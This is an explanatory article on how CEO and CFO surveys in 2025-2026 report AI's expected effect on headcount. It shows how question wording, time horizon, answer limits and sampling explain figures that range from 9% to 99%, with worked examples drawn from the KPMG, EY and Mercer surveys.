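# What CEOs Expect AI Investment to Do to Headcount, and How Survey Wording and Timing Shape the Answers

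## What executives are asked about AI and jobs

Many executive surveys from 2025 and 2026 include a question about whether company leaders expect artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce their company's headcount, leave it about the same or increase it. The organisation running the survey publishes the share who chose each answer, and one of those shares usually becomes a headline. These headlines differ so much that two from the same month could give a reader opposite ideas of what companies intend.

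### Who runs the surveys and who reads them

Consulting and accounting firms, including KPMG, Deloitte, McKinsey, Mercer and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), run many of the surveys that ask executives about AI and jobs. These firms also sell advice on the subjects they poll about, which is a possible source of bias, though not proof of it. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the CEOs in KPMG's 2026 US survey ranked cybersecurity first among their risks. In the interview about the results, the firm's US chief executive, Tim Walsh, called the weak security of old computer systems "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for KPMG.

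Business associations run other surveys. The Conference Board, a research group with corporate members, polled 775 leaders for a report, which *Only 5% of leaders expect AI to hike headcount* (Tilo, 2026) describes. Chief Executive Group, a publisher for CEOs and directors, polled 109 of them with the Long-Term Stock Exchange in April 2026. Corporate Board Member's *CEO-Board Survey Finds Big Workforce Changes Ahead Due To AI* reports the results.

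Central banks and universities survey companies too, mainly to follow sales, prices, wages and hiring. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) used such surveys to put the same AI questions to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Statistical offices measure how many companies use AI at all, but even estimates of current use can differ by a factor of four. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 18% of American businesses were using AI in December 2025, compared with 78% in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey a month earlier. Some of the gap probably arises because the Atlanta figure weights companies by number of employees, and large companies use AI more. Yotzov and colleagues also point to differences in timing, question wording, the mix of companies and the person filling in the form.

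Most respondents are chief executives (CEOs), chief financial officers (CFOs), other senior managers or company directors, and many samples include more than one of these groups. BCG (2026), for example, surveyed 2,360 executives, 640 of them CEOs.

Directors read the survey results because overseeing AI has become part of their work. In Chief Executive Group's poll, 52% of respondents said their boards review AI strategy and risk every quarter, and another 17% said theirs do so continuously. Investors want to know whether the money will pay off. Walsh told Fortune (2026) that companies that fail to keep up risk losing market share, and half of the CEOs in BCG's survey believe their own jobs depend on getting AI right. Governments look for early warning of unemployment. Deloitte's October 2026 poll of British CFOs came out while youth unemployment was rising, and The Straits Times' *AI to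 cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026) linked it to pressure on Andy Burnham's Labour government.

### How AI spending moves headcount

A company that buys AI tools can end up with fewer employees or more. It needs fewer if the tools let each employee do more and there is no extra work for them to do. It can then cut staff through layoffs or by not replacing people who leave. Yotzov and colleagues found that British executives who expected AI to shrink their workforce thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less.

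A company that uses AI ends up with more employees if the savings bring in enough new business. When a product costs less to make, the company can lower its price and sell more of it, and it needs people to do the additional work. AI can also create new tasks, such as checking what the software produces. Matt Rosenbaum, a researcher at the Conference Board, told reporters that removing one task can create new responsibilities elsewhere, so time saved doesn't always mean fewer employees.

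Simple arithmetic connects the two routes. Headcount equals output divided by output per worker, and for small changes this gives a rule of thumb:

percentage change in headcount ≈ percentage change in output − percentage change in output per worker

In an invented example, an insurer's 1,000 employees handle 100,000 claims a month, or 100 each. AI raises that to 110 each, a gain of 10%. If the number of claims grows by 4%, the rule gives a headcount change of 4 − 10 = −6%, which leaves about 940 people. (Dividing 104,000 by 110 gives 945, because the rule becomes slightly less accurate as the changes get larger.) If the insurer instead passes its savings on as lower premiums, wins customers and has 15% more claims to handle, the rule gives 15 − 10 = +5%, or about 50 more people, with the same productivity gain from AI.

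An executive who forecasts headcount is therefore forecasting both what the tools will do and how much the company will sell. They can be right about AI and wrong about jobs because the market turned. The rule also helps interpret answers that sound neutral. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *The CEO Agenda 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of CEOs conducted with the New York Stock Exchange, 45% were holding headcount flat, up from 31% a year earlier. A company with flat headcount can still be growing fast if output per worker grows just as fast. Similarly, executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years, which implies about 0.8% more output after rounding.

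Sales growth depends partly on how companies use the savings from AI. Just Capital (2026), a US non-profit that studies corporate behaviour, asked corporate leaders how they would distribute the profits from AI. In summer 2026, 72% named research and development, 54% named returns to shareholders and 40% named lower prices for consumers, up from 29% that spring. Payments to shareholders do little for a company's sales, and research may take years to raise them. Lower prices are the most direct way for AI to increase hiring, but most of these leaders did not name them.

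Each executive also answers for one existing company. If AI helps a start-up hire people, or helps a competitor win an insurer's customers and hire staff to serve them, the insurer's executive would not count those jobs. Yotzov and colleagues give this caution about their own employment figure, since their samples leave out firms that have not yet opened.

### What "AI investment" covers

"AI investment" can mean anything from a monthly software subscription to the construction of a data centre. BCG counts everything a company needs to benefit from AI, including technology and infrastructure, data, training, skilled staff and outside partners. By that definition, executives expected their organisations to spend about 1.7% of revenue on AI in 2026, compared with roughly 0.8% in 2025 and 0.6% in 2024. Technology companies expected to spend the most, at 2.1% of revenue, followed by financial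 institutions at 2.0%, while industrial and real-estate companies expected to spend only 0.8%.

BCG asked what organisations would do if their AI investments failed to produce the desired financial effect within 12 months. Seventy percent said they would stay the course or adjust their strategy, 24% would add resources or bring in outside experts, and only 6% would pull back.

In Chief Executive Group's poll, 60% of respondents were putting AI money into software, tools and platforms, 27% into retraining existing staff and 19% into new AI or technical talent. Larger commitments come from capital budgets, which pay for long-lived assets such as buildings, equipment and major computer systems. KPMG (2026) polled 100 CEOs of large US companies and found that 37% were giving AI between 5% and 10% of the 2026 capital budget, and 35% were giving it between 11% and 20%.

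The effect of AI investment on headcount depends on how the money is spent. A subscription to software that drafts customer replies can change staffing within months, whereas hiring AI engineers increases headcount before it can reduce it. Executives who answer a question about "AI investment" may have either in mind.

### Forecasts, plans and records

Executives can be asked what they expect to happen, what their company plans to do, which it largely controls, or what has already happened. News stories often blur these, though the answers can differ widely. In the Conference Board's survey, 39% of leaders expected AI to reduce full-time employment slightly over two years. Only 11% had built AI's likely effects into workforce and financial plans across the whole company, and another 35% had done so for some parts of it. Reports of past cuts and plans for future headcount can also differ.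 Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* reports that nearly a third of companies were already reducing headcount with AI, while 53% planned to increase their total headcount in 2026.

Those two figures can both be true because they measure different things. Net change is the change in a company's total headcount after both cuts and hiring. Gross reduction is a cut in some part of the company, whatever happens to the total. A bank that closes a call centre of 300 people and hires 400 engineers has a gross reduction of 300 and a net change of +100. In KPMG's October 2026 survey, 53% of CEOs planned reductions in some areas and 89% expected total headcount to grow. The same distinction applies to forecasts for whole economies. Tilo notes that the research company Gartner predicts AI will eliminate 8.9 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create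 10.6 million, a net gain of 1.7 million.

The Bank of England's survey is a panel, which means it returns to the same companies in each round. Apart from the effect of members joining or dropping out, a change in its results means that companies changed their answers. A repeated cross-section draws a fresh sample each time, so its results can also change because different people responded. BCG's sample grew from 1,406 in 2024 to 1,803 in 2025 and 2,360 in 2026, so at least 557 of the latest respondents were new since the year before. They could account for some of the apparent doubling in AI spending, although BCG notes that the companies' average revenue stayed almost the same.

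### The margin of error

Even a well-drawn sample can mislead by luck. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that random sampling alone would produce. The usual version is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster drew many random samples, about 95 in 100 would give a share within the margin of error of the true share. If 50% of 100 CEOs in a hypothetical poll expect cuts, p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0025, whose square root is 0.05, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points.

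| Respondents | Margin of error for a 50% result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 45% to 55% |
| 1,200 | ±2.8 points | 47% to 53% |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a pollster needs four times as many respondents to halve it. Some headlines rest on small samples. Lagerquist (2026), in *46% of Canadian CEOs eyeing AI-driven growth with smaller staff, poll shows*, reports on a poll of 50 CEOs of large companies. Forty-six percent of 50 is 23 people, and the margin of error gives a range of about 32% to 60%.

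The margin-of-error formula holds only for random samples, in which every executive in the population has a known chance of selection. Most executive polls don't select people that way. Mercer's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), for instance, used answers that an outside fieldwork company collected online. If the executives who take part in such polls differ from those who don't, the results will be off by an amount that no formula can calculate, and a bigger sample won't fix this. For these polls, the margin of error is best read as a minimum.

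### The figures from 2026

Luck in the draw cannot explain the differences among the numbers that boards, investors and ministers had in front of them in 2026. The smallest of these polls has a margin of about 14 points, and the shares run from 9% to 99%:

- 9% of 100 US CEOs told KPMG that they expected targeted job cuts over the next year and put them down to AI.
- 16% of the CEOs and directors in Corporate Board Member's report expected AI to bring a net reduction within a year, and 53% expected one within five years.
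- 20% of 1,200 CEOs in 21 countries told EY-Parthenon that AI would reduce hiring, according to Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*.
- 39% of respondents in McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* expected AI to reduce headcount over the next year.
- 44% of about 750 US CFOs planned some AI-related job cuts, Fortune (2026) reported in March.
- 46% of 50 Canadian CEOs had their eye on growth with a smaller staff.
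- 52% of British CFOs told Deloitte that they expected AI to cut headcount.
- 53% of 400 US CEOs told KPMG that they were planning reductions in some areas.
- 60% of more than 2,000 business decision-makers told the property company JLL that they expected their workforce to grow, according to Employee Benefit News' *Why 60% of leaders believe AI will lead to workforce growth*.
- 99% of executives told Mercer that they expected AI to lead to at least some headcount reduction within two years, a result that became "99% of CEOs" in the headline of TechRadar's *AI alone is not enough*.

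## Cuts in some areas or a smaller company: wording and time horizon

Two of the figures in that list, the 9% from early 2026 and the 53% from that autumn, came from KPMG's surveys of chief executives of large US companies. In KPMG's 2025 survey, 35% were planning AI-related reductions. The share therefore fell from 35% to 9% and then rose to 53% in little more than a year, but the 9% is not directly comparable with the other two figures. In early 2026 KPMG asked about a shorter period and reported the answers differently, and in the autumn it went back to its earlier wording.

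### Three surveys side by side

KPMG publishes its main survey, the CEO Outlook, every autumn. KPMG's *CEO Outlook* (2025) reports the American results, from 400 US CEOs among the 1,350 surveyed in 11 countries. Between the annual surveys, KPMG runs a smaller pulse survey of 100 US CEOs. The two samples contain similar companies, since all had annual revenue above $500 million and more than a third of the American ones had more than $10 billion.

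The table's dates for the pulse survey come from Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). Its dates for the October 2026 survey cover the worldwide fieldwork and come from EconoTimes' *African CEOs Report Rising Cybersecurity Investment Amid Growth Risks* (2026).

| | US survey, 2025 | US pulse survey, early 2026 | US survey, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
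| Fieldwork | 5 August to 10 September 2025 | 26 January to 17 February 2026 | 11 August to 21 September 2026 |
| Respondents | 400 CEOs | 100 CEOs | 400 CEOs |
| Period for cuts | Next two to five years | Next year | Next two to five years |
| Scope of cuts | "Some areas" | "Targeted areas" | "Some areas" |
| Place of AI | Part of the question | A cause that CEOs could give for their cuts | Part of the question |
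| Answers per CEO | Several | Apparently one, on AI's effect on the workforce | Several |
| Share with cuts | 35% | More than 20%, including 9% because of AI | 53% |

In its annual survey, KPMG asked CEOs how AI was changing their long-term workforce strategy. In 2025, 73% said they were retaining and retraining their most promising staff, 65% were redesigning roles, 64% were hiring people with AI skills and 35% were planning for reductions in some areas. The shares add up to 237%, so KPMG must have let CEOs choose several answers. A CEO who expected AI to remove 200 call-centre jobs and create 300 others could choose both reductions and hiring.

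In the pulse survey, by contrast, 55% of CEOs expected to increase hiring as a direct result of AI, and 36% expected no net change in their workforce. These add up to 91%, which suggests that each CEO gave one answer. If so, a CEO who planned to cut 200 jobs and create 300 would probably choose more hiring.

### The 35% is an American result

The 35% is the American figure, although Axios described it as the share of "global chief executives" who were planning reductions. HCAMag's *Most CEOs planning to increase headcount, report finds* (2025) gives 41% for the same answer among all the CEOs in the survey. Worldwide, 71% of CEOs were retaining and retraining staff and 61% were hiring for AI skills, compared with 73% and 64% in the US report. Lichtenberg also gives 35% as the year-earlier figure for the US survey of October 2026.

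The mistake is easy to make because the US report describes the whole sample of 1,350 in its introduction and notes on method, and the sentence giving the 35% doesn't mention a country. If KPMG counted every CEO equally, about 554 of the 1,350 were planning reductions in 2025, including 140 Americans. That leaves 414 of the other 950, or 44%, so American CEOs were less likely than others to be planning cuts. Comparing the worldwide 41% with the American 53% from 2026 gives a rise of 12 points, but the rise among US CEOs was 18.

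### What the 9% measures

KPMG reported in its pulse survey that more than one in five CEOs expected workforce reductions in targeted areas over the next year, and that 9% of CEOs, "slightly less than half" of that group, attributed the reductions to AI. The survey covered 100 CEOs, so the 9% represents nine people out of at least 21 who expected reductions. Given random sampling error alone, the true share of all CEOs could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

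The 9% is also exactly what remains after the 55% who expected more hiring and the 36% who expected no net change, so KPMG may have asked a single question about AI's effect on the workforce, with a reduction as the third possible answer. In that case, the nine CEOs expected AI to make their companies smaller. Or they may have expected AI to remove jobs only in targeted areas, as KPMG wrote, and some of their companies could have been growing overall.

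KPMG's *U.S. CEOs Sustain AI Investments and Pursue M&A Amidst Subdued Confidence* (2026), the press release for the survey, doesn't settle the matter, because the workforce question isn't among the nine questions in the results tables at the end. The press release also shortens "no net workforce change" to "no change", which hides any cuts offset by new hiring.

Journalists mostly reported the 9% as a net figure. According to Axios, 9% of CEOs planned "to reduce their workforce because of AI investments" in 2026. Business Chief's *Why KPMG US's CEO Thinks Leaders Should Measure AI Impact* reported that fewer than one in 10 business leaders planned to reduce headcounts, without giving AI as the cause. A reader would conclude that more than 90% expected no cuts, although KPMG had found that more than one in five expected them somewhere in the company. It is safest to report that 9% of CEOs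 expected AI to lead to cuts in at least part of their company within a year.

The 55% also needs careful reading, because headcount depends on departures as well as hiring. A retailer that normally hires 500 people a year might hire 600 because of AI. If 700 people leave that year, its headcount still falls by 100.

Another 9% figure, which appeared in October, is not about jobs. Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% of the 400 CEOs said current AI models had been transformational in their organisation.

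### How a longer period raises the share

When the question covers several years, a CEO can answer yes if the company expects cuts at any time in that period, so the share should rise as the period gets longer. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that 9% of companies make AI-related cuts in any one year, and that each year's 9% is a fresh random draw. The share of companies that have made such cuts at least once after n years is:

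share = 1 − (1 − 0.09)ⁿ

This comes to 17% after two years, 25% after three and 38% after five. The 35% from 2025 covered two to five years, so it falls within the model's range. The same CEOs could have given both answers a few months apart without changing their minds about AI.

A company that cuts jobs this year is probably more likely than others to cut again next year, which would make the five-year share lower than the model predicts. If AI tools keep improving, more companies may cut each year, which would raise the share. The Corporate Board Member poll offers a rough check, because the same CEOs and directors answered for both periods. Starting from the 16% who expected a net reduction within one year, the model gives 58% after five years, close to the 53% who expected one by then.

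KPMG's phrase "two to five years" is also somewhat vague. In autumn 2025, one CEO could read it as ending in 2027 and another as ending in 2030. According to the model's figures, that difference alone could double the share of CEOs who say yes.

Reports also differ on the period the headcount question covered. In the 2025 worldwide survey, 92% of CEOs planned to increase headcount. The KPMG (2025) press release gives the period as the next three years, but HCAMag and KPMG's summary of the Luxembourg results give it as the next 12 months. Three years is more likely to be right, since KPMG used it in its account of the worldwide results and for the headcount question in 2026. Someone who believes the 12-month version will think that nearly every large company planned to expand its workforce within a year.

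### Cutting and growing at once

Asking about cuts in "some areas" raises the share of CEOs who say yes, much as asking about a longer period does, because a cut in any one department is enough for a yes. Suppose a company has ten departments, each with an independent 7% chance of losing jobs to AI. The chance that at least one loses jobs is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. About half of such companies could truthfully report reductions in some areas, even though 93% of the departments across all the companies lost no jobs. The chances in a real company wouldn't be independent, but a company with many departments has many opportunities to answer yes, and KPMG surveys only large companies.

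The October 2026 survey has both kinds of question in it, and the CEOs who were planning reductions must overlap with those who expected total headcount to grow over the next three years. Simple counting gives the smallest possible overlap:

1. The 53% who were planning reductions are 212 CEOs.
2. The 89% who expected growth are 356 CEOs, which leaves 44 who did not.
3. Even if all 44 were planning reductions, the other 168 CEOs with reductions planned must also have expected growth.

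Those 168 CEOs are 42% of the sample, which is also what the shortcut 53 + 89 − 100 gives. The largest possible overlap is 53%, if every CEO who was planning cuts also expected growth. So at least 168 of the 212 CEOs with cuts planned, or about four in five, expected to end up with more employees. (This assumes that all 400 answered both questions.)

American CEOs aren't unusual in expecting both reductions in some areas and headcount growth. EconoTimes reports that among 176 African chief executives in the 2026 survey, 56% expected reductions in selected areas and 84% expected headcount to grow, so at least 40% expected both. The worldwide figures for 2025 were 41% and 92%, so at least 33% expected both.

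Journalists led with different results. International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026) opened with the 89%, while Fortune's summary of Lichtenberg's article opened with the 53%. Both openings were accurate, and each article gave the other figure further down.

The same survey also shows how much the scope of a question matters. At most 11% of these CEOs expected a smaller company, since 89% expected growth. Asking about "some areas" instead of the whole company gave a figure at least 42 points higher, among the same people in the same weeks. The two questions aren't perfectly matched, because the one about cuts concerned AI over two to five years, while the one about headcount covered changes from any cause over three years. Even so, the gap is more than twice the rise in planned cuts between 2025 and 2026.

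Most CEOs expected only small growth. Sixty percent expected headcount to rise by less than 5% over three years, 26% expected a rise of 6% to 10%, and 2% expected 11% to 25%. A rise of 5% over three years is about 1.6% a year. For example, an insurer with 10,000 employees might cut 400 claims staff and add 600 people in sales and technology, ending with 10,200, a rise of 2%. Its CEO would be counted among the 53% planning cuts, the 89% expecting growth and the 60% expecting growth of less than 5%.

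Growth this small can easily turn into a reduction. By the rule of thumb linking headcount to output, the insurer's 2% growth might come from 12% more business and a 10% rise in output per worker. If business grew by only 9%, headcount would fall by about 1%.

### The rise from 35% to 53%

Of the three surveys, only the 2025 and 2026 annual surveys used nearly the same question. KPMG surveyed 400 US CEOs both times, at the same time of year, about the same time horizon and the same kind of cuts. The 18-point rise is unlikely to be chance alone, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points between two random samples of 400. If different CEOs took part each year, that could still account for some of the rise.

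The other three workforce answers also rose. The share of CEOs redesigning roles went from 65% to 86%, the share hiring for AI skills from 64% to 79%, and the share retaining and retraining staff from 73% to 83%. The 73% comes from KPMG's 2025 report; Lichtenberg gives 75% for that year. The average CEO chose about 2.4 of the four answers in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026, since the shares add up to 237% and 301%.

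Some of the rise in planned cuts may be part of this general increase. If all four answers had become more common in the same proportion, the share of CEOs planning reductions would have gone from 35% to about 44%, accounting for roughly half of the 18-point rise. The other half came from reductions becoming more common relative to the other three answers. The calculation is crude, but it's a reason not to treat the whole rise as a new enthusiasm for cutting jobs.

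CEOs may have chosen more answers because they had more definite plans. In the pulse survey, 67% had only an initial idea of how AI would change existing roles and had not redefined any, while 29% had well-defined roles that accounted for AI. Some CEOs who planned no reductions in 2025 may not have made any plans yet. A change in the questionnaire, such as a higher limit on the number of answers, would have a similar effect on the totals.

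Lichtenberg asked Walsh, KPMG's US chief executive, how more CEOs could be planning cuts while more were also retraining, redesigning roles and hiring. "You've got to discount the percentages," Walsh said, but "directionally I agree with all of that." He said most businesses want higher productivity in parts of their operations, where they will either need fewer people or be able to do more.

This is good advice for comparing the two annual surveys, where the question stayed the same. It would have misled anyone who used it in March 2026. The drop from 35% in the annual survey to 9% in the pulse would have suggested that CEOs were giving up on AI-related cuts, but seven months later KPMG published its 53% figure.

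The annual surveys suggest that more CEOs of large US companies were planning to cut jobs in some areas because of AI in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. But the surveys don't support the idea that these companies expected to shrink overall, since nearly nine in ten expected to grow.

Walsh's account of KPMG itself fits this pattern. *CEOs are using one number in the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as expecting labour to make up less of the cost of each client project and technology to make up more, while the firm handles "a lot more volume". Walsh said KPMG's headcount had not fallen, but the firm was hiring different people, including many more technologists. In October he told Lichtenberg that a year earlier reporters had opened their interviews by asking when he would halve his workforce. "I'm not seeing a significant reduction," he said.

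The KPMG figures also don't measure the size of the planned cuts. A CEO who intends to close a team of 12 counts towards the 53% as much as one who intends to cut 5,000 jobs.

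## Answer choices, and whose workforce the question is about

KPMG apparently let the CEOs in its annual surveys choose as many workforce answers as they liked, and 53% of the American CEOs surveyed in October 2026 chose reductions in some areas. In spring 2026, EY-Parthenon, the strategy consulting arm of the accounting firm EY, offered CEOs around the world a similar list but let them choose only two answers. Twenty percent chose "reducing hiring in certain roles". In a May press release, EY (2026) described this as a fall from 46% in 2024, and Brightmine repeated the comparison without mentioning the two-answer limit. Some, and perhaps much, of that fall comes from a change in the question.

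### How EY's question changed

EY-Parthenon surveys CEOs of large companies every quarter. FT Longitude, a research and marketing division of the Financial Times Group, runs the survey online and anonymously. The three most recent rounds with a published workforce result each had 1,200 respondents.

| Fieldwork | November to December 2025 | March to April 2026 | August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
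| Whose workforce | The CEO's own company | The CEO's own company | "Many companies" |
| Effect in question | Lower overall headcount | Less hiring in certain roles | Meeting growth targets with fewer people |
| Period | 2026 | Next three years | Long term |
| Answer format | Five-point scale of agreement | Up to two choices from seven | Apparently agreement with a statement |
| Result | 24% | 20% | 46% of Canadian CEOs at large companies |

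The wording for late 2025 appears in a Canadian edition of the results, based on the answers of 50 Canadian CEOs (EY, 2026). The CEOs rated statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". One statement was that the company's AI investments would lead to "a reduction in overall headcount in 2026", and another was that the investments would lead it to "maintain or increase hiring in 2026" as it looked for new types of talent.

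These statements are probably the source of two worldwide figures in EY's January press release, *CEOs double down on AI, transformation and M&A to drive growth* (2026), which reports that 24% of CEOs expect AI to reduce headcount and 69% expect to "maintain current levels of employment" or hire new talent. The press release's wording changes the meaning of the second figure, because a company that maintains its hiring can still shrink if more people leave than join. A CEO could truthfully agree with both statements, so the two figures are separate results and the remaining 7% isn't a group of undecided CEOs.

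The same press release says that 46% of CEOs expected lower headcount in January 2025. A different mix of companies can't explain much of the drop to 24%. EY (2025) surveyed CEOs in 20 countries that January and added only Sweden a year later. If Sweden supplied about as many CEOs as Canada (50) or Australia (60), it made up around 5% of the sample and could not have moved the result by more than about 5 points. The mix of company sizes was also almost identical.

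So the fall from 46% to 24% looks like a real change of opinion, provided that EY used the same statement both times. The firm's own descriptions leave some doubt about that. In January 2026 it called the 46% the share expecting a reduction in headcount, and in May it called the same 46% the share expecting a reduction in hiring. A company that hires less doesn't shrink if fewer people leave, so at most one of these descriptions can be exact. (The differing dates, "January 2025" and "2024", are less of a puzzle, as the CEOs probably answered late in 2024 for a report published in January.)

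The fall from 46% to 20% is much weaker evidence. EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), the full report on the spring wave, shows that EY asked CEOs how AI would alter their workforce strategy over three years. In shortened form, the seven possible answers were:

- redesigned jobs that combine people and AI
- retraining for large numbers of current staff
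- more recruitment for AI, data and digital work
- a different spread of staff across locations
- more use of temporary or outside workers
- less hiring in certain roles
- no major change

None of these options is a reduction in headcount. A CEO who intended to lay off 500 people could choose less hiring in certain roles, which is different from layoffs, or perhaps redesigned jobs. Yet the May press release said that CEOs were changing their workforce strategies "to unlock value rather than reduce headcount". That may well have been their intention, but EY hadn't offered them an answer that said otherwise.

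The difference between 24% in December and 20% in April is also not evidence of a further small decline, because the questions differed. The April question covered three years instead of one, and a CEO could choose the answer even if it applied to only a few roles. Both changes should have raised the share. The two-answer limit should have lowered it, and the published results don't show which effect was larger.

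### What a two-answer limit does

When CEOs can choose only two answers, the shares add up to at most 200%. Six of the seven options in the spring list described a change, so even if every CEO chose two of those six, the six would average only 33%. Redesigning roles got 44% and reskilling got 42%, which left less room for the other options.

If all 1,200 CEOs expected to hire fewer people in some roles, but every one of them thought redesign and reskilling would be bigger changes, the share for reduced hiring would be 0%. The 20% is the share of CEOs who put reduced hiring among the two changes they most wanted to mention. It equals the share who expected reduced hiring only if no one who expected it used both answers on other changes.

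EY's Australian office described the result more carefully in *Australian CEOs prioritise reskilling over job cuts as AI adoption accelerates* (2026). Of 60 Australian CEOs, 44% ranked reskilling as a first or second priority, 41% ranked role redesign that highly, 30% more hiring for AI, data and digital roles, and 20% (12 people) less hiring in certain roles. The headline still overstates the result, because "job cuts" was not an answer choice.

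KPMG's US results give an idea of how much a limit on the number of answers could matter. In October 2026, those CEOs chose an average of 3.0 answers out of four. If KPMG had allowed only two, and every answer had lost votes in the same proportion, the share choosing reductions would have fallen from 53% to about 35% without any change in companies' plans. In practice the losses would be uneven, because an executive limited to two answers may leave out the least flattering one.

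In the spring survey, EY also asked CEOs to name up to two of the most significant risks to their business. Geopolitical conflict was named by 56%, up from 28% in September 2025, when technology disruption and access to talent were the leading concerns. War in the Middle East had given CEOs a new worry, and because they could name only two risks, a CEO could drop AI from the list while worrying about it as much as before.

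Even without a limit, people tend to choose fewer items from a list than they would accept if asked about each one. Jolene Smyth, Don Dillman and colleagues tested this in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006). They gave some respondents a list and told them to tick everything that applied, and asked others to answer yes or no to every item on the same list. In all 16 comparisons, the yes-or-no group accepted more items and spent longer on the question. The likely reason is that people who have ticked a few good answers feel finished and skim the rest. The respondents were students, and busy executives might skim more or less. But the result suggests that if EY had asked a separate yes-or-no question about reducing hiring in certain roles, more than 20% would have said yes.

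### Agreeing with a statement

The format that EY used in late 2025 avoids competition between answers, because CEOs rate every statement. Its weakness is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported a classic experiment on this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They put opposite statements to two random groups of Americans:

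1. The first group read that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and 60% agreed.
2. The second group read that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and 57% agreed.

The groups differed only by chance, so the two shares should have added up to at most 100%. They added up to 117%, so roughly one person in six would have agreed with whichever statement they were shown. A newspaper that saw only one version could have reported that most Americans blamed individuals, or that most blamed society, depending on the version.

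Schuman and Presser found the tendency to agree mainly among people with less education, so it may be weak among CEOs. EY's results show no obvious sign of it either. The shares for lower headcount (24%) and for steady or higher hiring (69%) add up to 93%, although that doesn't rule out CEOs who agreed with both. Any agreement bias would raise both shares, and a researcher who saw only the 24% couldn't detect it.

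The order of questions can matter even more. In a 1948 experiment, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let American reporters do the same. People who had just claimed this right for American reporters apparently felt they had to grant it to Communist reporters too.

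A CEO's answers could affect each other in the same way. In the chart from the Canadian edition, the headcount statement comes directly after one about whether the company has clear accountability for what AI does, including its impact on the workforce. A CEO who has just agreed with that may be less willing to agree that AI will shrink the company, or may find it easier to admit after claiming to have the matter in hand. (The order in a chart isn't always the order on the questionnaire.)

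A pollster can measure such effects by randomly splitting the sample in half and giving each half a different version of the question. With 600 CEOs in each half and shares of around 25%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points. Offering half of the CEOs the spring list and asking the other half a yes-or-no question about reduced hiring would show how much of the 20% comes from the format.

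### "Many companies" and the CEO's own

In autumn 2026 the question was about other people's companies. Human Resources Director's *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (2026) reports that 46% of Canadian CEOs at large companies thought many companies would reach their long-term growth targets with a smaller workforce than they have today. According to the article's first sentence, however, these CEOs believe that AI will let "their organizations" grow with fewer employees. Lagerquist's headline about 46% of Canadian CEOs eyeing growth with smaller staff also implies the CEOs' own companies, and it appears to rest on the same finding.

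The difference is large because a CEO can believe the general statement and reject it for the company they run. If one company in five is going to meet its targets with fewer people, every well-informed CEO could agree that many companies will do so, but only 20% could say it about their own. "Many" is also vague. One CEO may take it to mean hundreds of companies and another may take it to mean most of them, so they could disagree about the statement while expecting the same future.

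Lydia Iacovou, a human resources executive at the Ontario toll-highway operator 407 ETR, said in the same article that efficiency gains could eventually affect the size of the workforce but "we're not chasing that today". She could agree that many companies will grow with fewer people in the long term and still answer no to a question about her own company's plans for next year.

Questions about others can also bring out what respondents would rather not say about themselves. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, and chief executives have reasons not to say they plan to employ fewer people, even in an anonymous survey. Robert Fisher's *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993) found that asking people what others would do reduced the bias on sensitive subjects and made no significant difference on neutral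 ones. On that reading, some of the 46% were describing their own plans, while others were repeating what they had read about Amazon or Microsoft. The figure doesn't show how many were in each group, so it is best used as a measure of what CEOs think is happening to business in general.

EY's figures of 46%, 24%, 20% and 46% don't show a trend in CEOs' interest in smaller workforces, because the first three are worldwide shares of CEOs describing their own companies, while the last is from Canada and concerns companies in general. In Canada's spring survey, 20% of 50 executives chose reduced hiring among their two answers. The autumn's 46% is more than double that share half a year later, but the autumn question no longer had the two-answer limit, the three-year period or the reference to the CEO's own company.

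In the worldwide survey from autumn, four in five CEOs believed that AI would affect roles, skills and the organisation of work more than the size of the workforce over the next three years. Because this only compares the two effects, it is compatible with almost any forecast for jobs. A CEO who expected to redesign every role and cut a tenth of them would agree, and so would one who expected to cut nobody.

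### How "some reduction" reaches 99%

Mercer reported the highest share, with 99% of executives expecting AI to lead to at least some headcount reduction within two years. Journalists made this finding sound more dramatic. Tech.co's *Study* describes the 99% first as CEOs preparing for layoffs, then as businesses expecting some reduction, and then as CEOs preparing to cut staff. *CEOs planning job cuts* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes near-universal agreement that layoffs will happen, among a sample of 825 top executives and 1,650 human resources leaders in 16 countries.

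A company can reduce headcount without layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled. Top executives usually include finance, technology and operations chiefs as well as CEOs, so Mercer's result doesn't support a statement about 99% of CEOs.

The words "at least some" suggest that Mercer's figure combines every answer from a tiny cut to a very large one, leaving out only the executives who expected none. To be in that last group, an executive has to believe that AI won't remove a single job in two years, which is a bold forecast for a large company.

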